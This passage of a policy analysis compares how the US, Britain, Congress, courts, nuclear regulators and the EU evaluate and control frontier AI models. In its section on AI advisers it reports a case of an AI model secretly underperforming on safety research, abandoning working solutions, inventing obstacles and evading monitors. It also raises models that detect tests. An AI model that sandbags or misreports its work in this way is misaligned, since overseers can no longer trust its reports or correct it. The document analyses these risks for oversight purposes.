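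There was also no agreed scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic is now drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attack then takes, and how easily others could find the method. Such a scale would have improved the argument in June. But if the government adopts it, officials will be judging companies' products by a standard the companies wrote.

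Anthropic also says that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. CAISI has not published those tests, so the public has only Anthropic's summary of them.

### What the American and British testers have to work with

The UK AI Security Institute, usually shortened to AISI, does the same kind of work as CAISI with far more money.

| | CAISI, United States | AISI, United Kingdom |
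|---|---|---|
| Staff | About 30 | More than 100 technical staff |
| Annual budget | $10 million, or about $15 million with a loan | £66 million (about $89 million) |
| Proposed or promised increase | A House bill would provide $20 million a year | An extra £120 million (about $161 million) |
| Evaluations | More than 40 by July 2026 | More than 30 models by December 2025 |
| Power to block a release | None | None |

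Rasser gives the number of CAISI's staff and evaluations, and AISI publishes its own staff numbers and budget. The British government promised the extra money in October 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Press reports put AISI's budget at six to ten times CAISI's. The estimates vary partly because only some count the American loan.

The faults that each body finds are more informative than its evaluation count, since a quick test and a long study can each count as one evaluation. Transformer reports that OpenAI's published safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have reported some privately, but the difference is what one would expect from the two bodies' budgets.

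The Institute for Progress estimates that CAISI needs at least $84 million a year for the work the administration has already given it. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsored the House bill, thinks the figure is closer to $100 million.

More money would not make CAISI independent. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. His successor resigned within months, and the head of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent body, is now also its acting director. In the autumn CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Some people welcome the closer tie because it could bring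 the centre more influence and money, but critics fear that officials could change or suppress findings.

They have some grounds for this. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to two White House officials on 26 June about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings on frontier models (Budd (2026)). The halt may not be total, since the centre's website lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released that month. But if CAISI publishes only on Chinese models, its findings give the public little help with decisions about American releases.

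CAISI's official tasks can also conflict. It tests models for dangers to national security, but it is also the industry's main point of contact in government. It must oppose "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation of American technology, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. A finding that an American model is dangerous could help foreign regulators argue for rules CAISI is supposed to oppose.

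### How Congress lost its technical office

Congress once had its own technical advisers. It created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972, under a board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party. The office had fewer than 200 staff and wrote about 750 reports.

Its work on missile defence shows why a legislature might want such a body. In 1984 the physicist Ashton Carter wrote a paper for the office on President Reagan's plan for a shield against Soviet missiles. Carter concluded that a near-perfect defence was too remote a prospect to base policy on. The Pentagon wanted the office to withdraw the paper, but the office asked outside experts to check it and then stood by it. Congress could therefore use a technical judgement that the executive disliked but could not suppress.

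Republicans won both houses in 1994 and closed the office in September 1995 to cut Congress's own spending. The office had cost about $22 million a year, which is roughly $45 million in today's money and several times CAISI's current appropriation. Critics complained that it duplicated other bodies' work and that its reports took too long, often 18 months or more. Congress never repealed the law that created the office, so it could reopen the office by funding it again.

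Several smaller arrangements have partly replaced it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, set up a science and technology team in 2019 that has grown to more than 100 people. The Congressional Research Service explains technical subjects to members, and outside fellowships place engineers in congressional offices. These sources can help Congress draft a sensible threshold or question a witness. None of them routinely tests frontier models, so Congress still depends on the executive, a developer or a foreign government to check a disputed result.

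Reviving the old office would help with questions that allow time for study, such as which capabilities a licensing law should cover. It would not have helped much in June, when the controls began and ended within 18 days. For disputes like that, Congress would need people who already had access to the models.

### When the licensor relies on the licensee

The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when a regulator makes the final decision but the manufacturer has most of the knowledge. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new aircraft before airlines can fly it. The law lets the agency delegate much of the checking to the manufacturer's employees, who act on the agency's behalf while the company pays them. By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans to Boeing, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general.

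Boeing had added software called MCAS to the 737 MAX, which pushed the aircraft's nose down if a sensor indicated that it was pointing too high. During development, Boeing changed the software so that it could move the horizontal tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6, and could act at low speeds. Key FAA officials did not know about these changes. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time, and faulty readings set it off on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

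In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the FAA had formal authority throughout, but Boeing had real authority over the part that mattered. Boeing later admitted in a settlement with prosecutors that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decided on pilot training. Some Boeing employees who worked on the FAA's behalf had also reported pressure from managers. Congress responded in 2020 with a law that requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information and gives the FAA more control over the manufacturers' employees who act for it.

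The FAA had delegated safety checks for decades while flying became much safer, and no regulator could recheck every bolt, so the case does not prove that delegation is always a mistake. The agency failed because it delegated the review of a new and dangerous feature without keeping enough knowledge to notice when the feature changed. Frontier developers also change their models and safeguards after testing. Testing one version before release therefore gives little assurance about a later version, unless the developer must report the changes and someone in government can judge which of them matter.

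CAISI would start from a weaker position than the FAA, which employs tens of thousands of people. In the case of the 737 MAX, other countries' regulators were a useful check. China and the European Union grounded the plane before the United States did.

### Choosing the evaluators

Government can add to its own expertise by using outside evaluators. In October 2026 the company Scale AI published DualChem, the first benchmark from its partnership with CAISI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that its 600 questions test how models handle chemistry that could be used for good or harm. The government chose the subject, and Scale tested about 30 models. The models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous. Scale keeps the questions private so that developers cannot train their models on them.

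This gives CAISI a benchmark it might have struggled to build alone. But Meta, which develops frontier models, bought 49% of Scale in 2025. Scale's policy chief says the government must do the analysis and make the policy decisions. It can do that properly only if CAISI has people who can spot flaws in the benchmark.

Rasser proposes several competing accredited evaluators. As with two approvers, a second evaluator helps only if it can catch errors the first one misses. Competition could make evaluation worse if developers choose their own evaluators, because strict ones will lose customers. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI now rest entirely on tests run by the companies themselves or by vendors they select. It proposes a clearinghouse to provide accreditation and funding.

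An experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat supports this idea. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013) tested a system in which auditors went to randomly chosen factories, were paid from a central pool and faced spot checks. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show which mattered most, and measuring a factory's pollution is easier than evaluating an AI model. The result is still a strong reason to object to the FRONTIER Act's plan for developers to hire their own auditors, even if the government licenses those auditors.

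### Experts for judges and duties to disclose

Courts can already get independent advice, because federal rules of evidence let a judge appoint an expert instead of relying only on those the parties hire. In 1996 Judge Sam Pointer used this power in litigation over silicone breast implants, where the two sides' experts disagreed about whether implants caused disease throughout the body. He appointed a panel of four scientists, who reported in 1998 that the evidence did not support the link.

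The panel took about two years, but a judge reviewing an emergency order on a frontier model would have days or weeks. The judge would need experts with security clearances and no ties to the developer or its competitors. A court could keep a list of such people, but there may not be many. An ordinary challenge rests on the agency's record, so an expert could explain a test but usually could not replace it with a new one.

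Disclosure duties seem cheaper, since developers already have much of the information. They work best when secrecy is the only obstacle. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, gives the example of COMPAS, software that American courts use to predict whether offenders will commit more crimes. Its maker keeps the method secret, but a statistician could assess it if a law forced disclosure. Frontier models are harder to check because some can detect a test and change their behaviour. Even complete access to the weights and training records does not solve that problem.

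Rost compares six existing arrangements, including AISI and developers' voluntary commitments, and suggests that disclosure becomes less useful as the gap between system and overseer grows. But the sample is small and Rost did all the scoring. The arrangements for the most capable systems are also the newest and weakest, so poor design could explain part of the pattern. Disclosure would still have settled a good deal in June, because a few independent testers could have repeated Anthropic's comparison if the government had given them Amazon's prompts and the model's answers.

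### AI systems as advisers

If people with the right skills are scarce, officials could use an AI system to help check the evidence. A congressional committee could use one to look for errors in a developer's safety report, and a small agency could use hundreds of copies to search for jailbreaks. This could reduce the companies' advantage in staff faster than hiring could.

But the best models come from the companies under review, and those models may not always do their best work. On 4 November 2026 OpenAI reported, in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, that its GPT-6 Astra model had underperformed on some safety research without disclosing it. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. In OpenAI's tests on matched coding tasks, the model completed about 16% of the graded items when the work was described as capabilities research, but only about 10%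 when it was described as safety research. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work. OpenAI says the model would arguably have been right to openly refuse many of these tasks, such as teaching other models to evade monitors. The result therefore does not show that the model opposes safety research in general or would protect OpenAI from a regulator. A regulator should still worry, because the model hid its poor performance and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. The gap grew during training, and OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

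An AI adviser is easier to trust when it reports a fault than when it reports none. A person can check a reported jailbreak by running the prompt. But if the adviser reports finding nothing, the model under test may be safe, or the adviser may have searched badly, perhaps on purpose.

Officials could adapt OpenAI's comparison to tell the difference. They could plant known faults in test systems, describe half the work as routine software testing and the other half as a safety review, and compare the results. If the adviser found 80% of the planted faults in the first half and 50% in the second, officials would know not to rely on it when it found nothing. However, a model that recognised the exercise could behave well just until it ended. Using models from several developers would also help, though they might share weaknesses. Officials would still need some people who could design the exercise.

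### The case for pooling expertise

The opposite approach is to put all the government's specialists in one office. If a thorough evaluation takes ten people, an office of 30 can run three at once. If the government divides the same 30 people equally among four bodies, each has seven or eight, too few for one evaluation. A single office can also build up records of past tests, buy computing power in bulk and offer specialists enough interesting work to make up for lower pay. Developers would deal with one set of testers instead of four.

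This is a strong argument against giving Congress, the courts and every interested agency a full testing laboratory, but a weaker one for relying on CAISI alone. The shortage of specialists is partly a result of policy, since Britain has hired more than 100 technical staff for AISI even though most frontier developers are American. When one office does all the testing, a single instruction can also silence it. After CAISI reportedly received such an instruction in June, Congress and the public had no equivalent American source.

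A statute could keep most specialists in one laboratory without giving one official control over their results. It could require the laboratory to send every evaluation to designated congressional committees and, in a lawsuit, to the judge, under seal where necessary. A much smaller group that answered to Congress could then repeat selected tests. Repeating a test takes far fewer people than inventing one, so five or six engineers might be enough to check a claim like Amazon's if the law gave them access to the models.

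## The nuclear precedent: one agency, one committee and the split of 1974

For almost thirty years the United States kept most of its expertise on nuclear technology in one agency, and one small committee of Congress had access to the agency's secrets. The government had its own experts and Congress had a way to check them, which seems to solve two of the problems that frontier AI now raises. But the public gradually stopped trusting the agency's judgement on safety, and in 1974 Congress broke the agency up.

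### One commission with three jobs

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the government a near-monopoly on nuclear technology and created a five-member civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), to run it. President Truman had withdrawn his support for an earlier War Department bill, partly because it severely limited the president's power to dismiss the officials in charge. In Congress, Clare Boothe Luce, a Connecticut Republican, disliked the AEC's "vast dictatorial domestic powers" but feared for national security without them.

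In 1954 a second Act let private companies build and run reactors. The country did not urgently need the electricity. According to *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), officials mainly feared that Britain or the Soviet Union would take the lead in civilian nuclear power. The AEC now had to make weapons, promote civilian reactors and protect the public from those reactors. Willard Libby, one of its commissioners, worried in 1955 that nuclear power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

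A company needed two licences, one to build a reactor and another to run it. The AEC's staff reviewed each application, and so did a panel of part-time outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. The commissioners then decided whether to grant the licence, and they were free to ignore the committee's advice.

### A committee with access to the secrets

The 1946 Act also created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy to oversee the AEC. It had nine members from each house, of whom no more than five could belong to the same party. The 9/11 Commission later suggested the committee as a model for overseeing intelligence. The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* describes how it worked.

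The law required the AEC to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". All bills on atomic energy went to the committee, and when the two houses passed different versions, its members negotiated the compromise. It had about 20 staff, while the usual limit for a committee in 1946 was ten. From 1951, some AEC decisions had to wait 30 days so that the committee could block them, a power that *Chadha* would now rule out. The committee also held information that other committees could not get. Senator Stuart Symington served on the Armed Services Committee for 18 years but learned how many atomic weapons the country had only when he joined the joint committee.

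Harold Green, a lawyer who had worked for the AEC, and the political scientist Alan Rosenthal called this arrangement "the integration of powers" in their classic study, *Government of the atom* (1963). They argued that the atomic programme was too secret and too technical for Congress to supervise from outside, so Congress sent a few members inside. Those members relied on the AEC's information, could use its staff, and came to share in its decisions. An earlier version of the study, published in 1961, described the committee as a "legislative-administrative hybrid". Craig Hosmer, a member of the committee, complained in 1960 that nobody was sure which matters the committee should decide and which the AEC should.

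Secrecy and expertise explain why so few people took part. The committee's "positive sense of mission", which Green and Rosenthal identified, better explains why those people failed to restrain one another. Its members wanted more nuclear power soon. They fought the AEC bitterly in the mid-1950s, but mostly because they thought it was moving too slowly. In 1956 two of them introduced a bill to make the AEC build six pilot plants itself. The joint committee therefore met only one of the two conditions in Persson, Roland and Tabellini's model. It could often withhold its consent, but it had no conflicting interest over the growth of nuclear power.

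The nuclear precedent is a warning for any plan to give a few members of Congress privileged access to frontier models. Access would let them see the evidence, but they would also need a reason to use it against the programme.

### The Fermi reactor

In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a reactor on Lake Erie, about 30 miles from Toledo and 35 from Detroit. The reactor, later called Fermi 1, was a fast breeder, which makes more nuclear fuel than it uses. Engineers had much less experience with this type than with ordinary reactors. The outside safety experts told the AEC that there was not enough information to be sure the reactor could run at that site without endangering the public.

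Congress learned of this by accident. In June the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, was defending his budget before a House committee. To show that the industry was making progress, he said he would attend the reactor's groundbreaking ceremony on 8 August, although the AEC had not yet decided whether to allow construction. The next day another commissioner, Thomas Murray, revealed the experts' doubts. The joint committee asked for their report, but the AEC would hand it over only if the committee kept it confidential, and it refused to give the governor of Michigan a copy.

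On 2 August the commissioners approved the permit by three to one, with Murray against. The company had to settle the safety questions before it ran the reactor. Harold Vance, who voted for the permit, said, "We are doing something that we ordinarily would not do". He feared that waiting for proof of safety would delay an important programme.

The joint committee's chairman, Senator Clinton Anderson, was furious and asked his staff whether to split the promotion and regulation of nuclear power between two agencies. They advised against it, mainly because a purely regulatory agency would have trouble recruiting qualified people. Anderson settled for three smaller reforms in 1957. The safety experts' panel became a statutory body, its reports on licences had to be public, and every reactor application needed a public hearing. The AEC disliked all three, but Anderson attached them to a bill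 it badly wanted, which provided $500 million of government insurance against a reactor accident.

Three labour unions challenged the permit. The AEC held hearings and confirmed its decision, but an appeals court in Washington set it aside in 1960. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling by seven votes to two in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961). Everyone agreed that the AEC must find the reactor safe before it ran, but the unions argued that the AEC must be equally sure before construction. The Court accepted the AEC's view that a provisional finding was enough at the first stage, because reactor technology was changing fast and problems might be solved during construction.

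The justices gave two reasons for trusting the AEC's reading of the law. Judges customarily respect the interpretation of the officials who first put a statute into practice. The joint committee had also heard about the procedure many times without ever objecting, which the Court took as Congress's "de facto acquiescence". The Court's check on the AEC was therefore less independent than it looked, because it relied partly on the silence of a committee that wanted reactors built quickly.

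Justice William Douglas, in dissent, thought the later safety decision would come too late. Once a company had spent millions, he wrote, momentum would be on its side, and "No agency wants to be the architect of a 'white elephant.'" The majority answered that the company was building at its own risk and that the AEC had no authority to take the investment into account. The majority stated the law correctly, but Douglas was predicting how officials would behave.

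The AEC let the reactor start in 1963. In October 1966 a loose metal plate blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the fuel melted. The reactor shut down without harming anyone. The accident supports the experts' view that too little was known about the design, but the safety systems worked well enough to contain it.

### What broke the arrangement

The AEC's promotion of nuclear power created more work than its regulators could handle. Utilities ordered 20 reactors in 1966 and 31 in 1967, many of them far larger than any in operation. Between 1965 and 1970, the AEC's regulatory staff grew by about 50% while its caseload grew by about 600%. The average time to get a construction permit rose from about a year to more than 18 months, and utilities complained loudly.

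Larger reactors also weakened an important safety argument. Engineers had assumed that the building around a reactor would hold in any radioactive material even if the fuel melted. By 1967 an AEC task force had concluded that the buildings at the new plants might not, so safety depended heavily on emergency cooling. In late 1970 and early 1971 the AEC's own researchers tested emergency cooling on a model core nine inches long. About 90% of the emergency water ran out through the break without reaching the core.

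The model differed in many ways from a real reactor, so the tests did not prove that emergency cooling would fail. The AEC's response was more damaging than the results. Walker and Wellock report that the agency tried to keep the results from the public and even from the joint committee, because it was seeking the president's support for breeder reactors and was under pressure to license reactors faster. It had also moved money from research on the safety of ordinary reactors to the breeder programme. This is good evidence that promotion was distorting regulation, especially because it comes from the official historians of the AEC's successor.

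The courts then became less patient with the AEC. The National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect in 1970, required every federal agency to consider the environmental effects of its decisions. The AEC's new rules had its hearing boards ignore most environmental questions unless someone raised them, and exclude them entirely from hearings announced before March 1971. A citizens' group opposed to the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland sued. The D.C. Circuit's *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee, Inc. v. U.S. Atomic Energy Commission* (1971) held that the AEC's "crabbed interpretation" of the law made "a mockery of the Act".

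The court said that judges could probably overturn the AEC's final balance of costs and benefits only if it was arbitrary, but that they must strictly enforce the procedure Congress had laid down, even if this caused delay. The judges also thought it unrealistic to expect that an outsider with enough information, energy and money would always come forward to challenge the staff, so the boards had to examine the staff's work themselves.

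Ten years earlier, the Supreme Court had deferred to the AEC on a vague statute. The AEC lost in 1971 because Congress had since imposed a definite duty on it, in a law that did not come from the joint committee. A duty to answer the testers' report in writing would work the same way in an AI statute, because a judge could enforce it without deciding whether the model is dangerous.

The AEC's new chairman, James Schlesinger, decided not to appeal. In October 1971 he told an industry audience not to expect the AEC "to fight the industry's political, social, and commercial battles". But the disputes continued, and critics increasingly blamed the AEC's double role. After the Arab oil embargo of 1973, President Nixon also wanted a separate licensing agency, which he hoped would work faster. The split therefore had support from people who wanted stricter regulation as well as people who wanted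 quicker approvals.

President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974. *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025) dates the start of the two new agencies to 19 January 1975. Congress abolished the joint committee in August 1977. By then the committee's critics included the campaign group Common Cause, which had called it a "huckster for the nuclear power industry".

| Job | 1954–1974 | After the split |
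|---|---|---|
| Making weapons and promoting reactors | AEC | Energy Research and Development Administration, then the Department of Energy from 1977 |
| Writing safety rules | AEC | Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) |
| Licensing reactors | AEC | NRC |
| Hearing objections to a licence | AEC boards | NRC boards |
| Overseeing the work in Congress | Mainly the joint committee | Several committees, from 1977 |

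The split separated the promotion of nuclear energy from its safety regulation but left Madison's three powers combined in one agency. The NRC still makes rules, enforces them and holds hearings on individual licences, and the ordinary courts review its work.

### What the split achieved and what it cost

The NRC (2014) credits the split with making American oversight of the industry credible, but the agency is assessing the change that created it. Walker and Wellock make the more modest point that regulators now had the last word on safety, so nobody responsible for promoting nuclear power could overrule them. The Fermi permit shows why that was a real gain.

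It is much harder to show that reactors became safer. In March 1975, two months after the NRC opened, a technician looking for air leaks with a candle started a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. It burned for more than seven hours and nearly disabled the safety equipment. Four years later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The AEC had issued the construction permits for both plants, so the NRC inherited part of the problem. But the presidential commission that investigated Three Mile Island concluded that the NRC, as then organised, could not ensure an acceptable level of safety. It recommended replacing the five commissioners with a single administrator whom the president could dismiss. President Carter kept the five commissioners and gave the chair more authority.

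No accident at an American commercial reactor is known to have killed a member of the public through radiation, before or after 1975. That is a good record for both agencies, but it doesn't show which was better. The reforms after Three Mile Island, such as better operator training, probably did more for safety than the reorganisation.

The evidence on delay is just as mixed. Licensing had already slowed down under the AEC, as the figures for 1965 to 1970 show. Orders for new reactors collapsed in the 1970s, but demand for electricity was also growing more slowly and borrowing had become expensive. More recently, the owners of the two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia applied for licences in March 2008 and got them in February 2012, but the reactors did not enter commercial service until 2023 and 2024. The NRC's review was slow, at nearly four years, but construction took far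 longer. Regulation can also lengthen construction by requiring changes, so these dates do not show how much delay it caused in total.

### The president takes charge again

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which requires the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. In the order he complained that only two of the reactors authorised since 1978 had entered commercial operation, whereas 133 of those authorised between 1954 and 1978 had been completed. But the NRC was already the authorising agency for the last three years of the earlier period.

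An agency with enough staff can review carefully under a deadline, and 18 months is about the average time a construction permit took in 1970. Other parts of the policy go further towards undoing the split. In a second order, Trump told the Department of Energy, which inherited the job of promoting nuclear power, to approve some test reactors itself. In June 2025 he dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democrat on the NRC, without giving any of the causes that the NRC's statute requires. That requirement has almost certainly been unenforceable since the Supreme Court decided *Slaughter* in June 2026.

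When government funding lapsed in autumn 2025, the NRC stopped its normal operations. According to a notice on its website, it continued critical health and safety work and "essential progress" on tasks in Trump's order. The agency thus ranked the president's priorities alongside safety when it had to choose what to keep doing.

The two agencies remain separate in law, but one person can now direct both. Anderson's 1957 reform has proved more durable than removal protection. Trump ordered the NRC to cut the panel of safety experts to the minimum its statutory duties require, but he could not abolish it, because Congress had written it into law in 1957.

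### How far the comparison with AI holds

Officials have kept the 2026 review framework from the public, much as the AEC kept the Fermi report from the governor of Michigan.

CAISI's official tasks again mix promotion and control, and fear of losing to China now has the effect that fear of the Soviet Union had in 1954. Douglas's point about momentum also applies, because a developer has already paid to train a frontier model by the time officials test it, and a refusal would waste a large investment. Reviewing the developer's plans before training would reduce the pressure to approve the model, although nobody can yet reliably predict a model's abilities from those plans.

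Experts are scarce in both fields, but in AI most of them work for the developers. The AEC had its own laboratories and test reactors and owned the fuel, so its researchers could discover the cooling problem without a company's permission. The NRC also inherited a regulatory staff with 20 years of experience, whereas a new AI regulator would start with only CAISI's small staff. Anderson's staff were probably right in 1957 that separation would be hard without enough specialists, but their advice left the promoters in charge for another 17 years. For AI, paying for the specialists would be better than accepting the shortage as a reason to keep the two jobs together.

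Nuclear procedures are far too slow to copy. The Fermi permit was almost five years old when the Supreme Court ruled on it. The AEC's hearings on emergency cooling took up 135 days over a year and a half and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript. Competitors can overtake a frontier model within months, so a review of that length would usually amount to a ban.

A reactor also stays where it is built. The U.S. Supreme Court was reassured in 1961 because the Fermi reactor could reach full power only in steps, with a public hearing before each increase, and the AEC could halt the process at any step. Officials can similarly limit a model on a developer's own computers to a few customers at first, as they did with GPT-5.6, but they cannot do this with published weights.

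## The European Union: a different division of the same functions

The European Union has had a law covering the most capable AI models since 2024, and it assigns most of the work to one institution, the European Commission. The Commission is the Union's executive and also proposes nearly all its laws. The elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the 27 member states, then amend and pass them. The Court of Justice of the European Union hears challenges to the Commission's decisions.

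The EU's law is the AI Act, which Parliament and the Council amended in July 2026 through a package called the digital omnibus. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the amended text. The Act's nearest equivalent to a frontier model is a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". The Act puts duties on the provider of such a model, usually its developer, and lets the Commission intervene, but it does not require a licence.

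### One model's path through the Act

The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations is in the high-risk group. This is one-tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, so the notice may arrive months before the model's release. The company can argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission decides whether to accept the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and a company that disagrees can ask the Commission to reassess the designation after six months.

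The provider must test the model, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The AI Office organises the drafting of a code of practice, which the provider can follow to demonstrate compliance. The office is part of the Commission, and under the Act every reference to the office counts as a reference to the Commission.

If the provider's documents leave doubts, the Commission can demand more information and then, after consulting a board of national representatives, test the model itself. CAISI and its British counterpart rely on developers' cooperation for this kind of access. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the Commission to demand the weights, the source code and anything else the provider's own employees can reach. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging, so that the provider cannot learn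 the test questions by monitoring the testers. The Commission, not the developer, chooses any outside evaluators, which avoids the main weakness of the FRONTIER Act's auditors.

A scientific panel can send the Commission a "qualified alert" about a dangerous model. The Commission selects the panel's members, but they must be independent of AI companies and may not take instructions from anyone. The AI Act does not require the Commission to act on an alert, publish it or explain why it did nothing. America's reactor safety experts were in a similar position until 1957, when Congress required their reports on licences to be made public.

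The Commission may then "request" that the provider reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and it can fine a provider that refuses. It can request measures to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". A restriction or recall is harsher, but the AI Act requires only that it be "necessary and appropriate" and sets no expiry date. Under EU law, the courts would also require it to be proportionate. The FRONTIER Act still limits its officials more tightly, because their orders require an imminent catastrophic risk and lapse after 90 days unless renewed.

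The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could owe up to €1.2 billion. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply. The company's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the Commission's unredacted evidence if they keep it confidential, but they cannot read the internal documents of the Commission or the panel.

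The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. It reviews other decisions, such as a recall, only for legality. EU judges allow the Commission some latitude on technical questions, but since the merger case *Tetra Laval* (2005) they have also checked whether the Commission's evidence is accurate, reliable and complete. This is close to what Judge Leventhal wanted from American courts. A challenged decision stays in force unless the court suspends it.

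### One institution with several roles

| Job | Who does it | Who can stop or undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the compute threshold | Commission | Parliament or the Council |
| Writing the procedure for evaluations and fines | Commission | A committee of national officials, before adoption |
| Designating a model | Commission | Court of Justice |
| Testing a model | Commission, or experts it appoints | Court of Justice, if the provider challenges the demand for access |
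| Restricting or recalling a model | Commission | Court of Justice |
| Fining a provider | Commission | Court of Justice, which can also change the amount |

The Commission thus writes some of the rules, applies all of them and is the first to judge whether a company has broken them. It also has the conflict that damaged the Atomic Energy Commission, because the Act's first article lists both promoting the use of AI and protecting health and safety among its purposes.

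The Commission is harder to pressure than the US Secretary of Commerce. The EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from any government, and no government can dismiss one. The Commission's president can make an individual commissioner resign. Parliament can dismiss the whole Commission by a two-thirds vote but has never done so, although Jacques Santer's Commission resigned in 1999 when it expected to lose such a vote. EU judges are less secure than American ones because they serve six-year terms that national governments can choose not to renew.

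The Commission has combined similar roles in competition law for decades, and its case against Intel is some evidence that judicial review can restrain it. In 2009 it fined the chipmaker €1.06 billion for giving computer makers rebates that shut out a competitor. EU judges annulled the fine in 2022, and the Commission lost its final appeal in 2024. The courts can therefore overturn the Commission's judgement on a complex subject, but this case took 15 years, and a developer could not wait that long to learn whether it may sell a model.

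### A veto that Congress cannot have

The Commission can change the compute threshold through a delegated act, a rule that fills in or amends the less essential parts of a law. It must first consult experts from the member states. The change takes effect only if neither Parliament nor the Council objects within three months, a period that either can extend by another three. To object, Parliament needs a majority of all its members, and the Council a large weighted majority of governments.

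Either body can also revoke the power at any time, without the Commission's consent. The power runs for five years from August 2024 and then renews automatically unless one of them objects.

*Chadha* rules out this arrangement in the United States. The European veto is better designed than the one the Supreme Court struck down in that case because it applies to general rules. Parliament therefore cannot use it to rescue or punish a particular company, the kind of targeting that worried Justice Powell. An American statute could come close by requiring Congress to pass each new threshold into law before it takes effect, but a deadlocked Congress would then block every change.

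The European veto does not cover implementing acts, the rules the Commission writes about procedure. These go to a committee of national officials, and Parliament can complain about them but not block them. The Commission used this procedure for its regulation on evaluations and fines, which entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

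One paragraph of that regulation goes beyond procedure and allows the Commission, in an emergency, to order interim measures that keep a model off the market if it finds at first sight that the provider has broken the Act. The paragraph sets no maximum length for such an order.

The AI Act does not mention interim measures against these models. It authorised the Commission to write "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards", and a provider could argue that a power to ban a model is neither. Parliament and the Council wrote interim measures into their earlier laws on online platforms, which suggests that they would have done the same in the AI Act if they had meant to grant the power. In the Commission's favour, the Court of Justice held in *Camera Care* (1980) that the competition rules of the time gave it an implied power to order interim measures. The outcome of a challenge is uncertain,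 but the most immediate power to stop a release in Europe comes from a text that the Commission wrote and Parliament could not veto.

### Why there is no independent AI agency

The Union has many specialised agencies, so the legislature could have given these decisions to a body outside the Commission. Two rulings of the Court of Justice limit how much discretion such a body may have.

*Meroni* (1958) concerned a scheme that charged steel companies levies to subsidise imported scrap metal. The executive of the European Coal and Steel Community, the Union's forerunner, had let two private-law bodies run the scheme. Meroni, an Italian steelmaker, challenged its bill and won. The Court held that the executive could delegate only clearly defined powers, whose use judges could check against objective criteria. Delegating broad discretion, it reasoned, would let unaccountable bodies make policy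 and would upset the balance between the institutions.

The *ESMA* ruling (2014) relaxed this restriction. The United Kingdom, then a member state, objected to a law that let the European Securities and Markets Authority impose emergency bans on short selling, a way of betting that a price will fall. The Court upheld the power because the law limited it closely. The agency could act only against a serious cross-border threat to financial markets that national authorities had not dealt with adequately. It also had to consult other bodies, and each ban lapsed after three months unless the agency renewed it.

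An AI agency could probably be lawfully empowered to suspend a model for three months after a defined test found a defined capability. Letting an agency weigh a model's catastrophic risks against its economic benefits would be much harder to defend legally, so leaving such decisions with the Commission is safer.

American law has almost the opposite rule. Congress can give officials broad discretion over AI, but since *Slaughter* it cannot stop the president from dismissing them. The EU legislature can protect an agency's leaders from dismissal but must keep their discretion narrow. The Act requires the Commission to report by August 2029 on whether a separate agency is needed, so the Commission will be advising on whether to give up its own powers.

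### The first four months of enforcement

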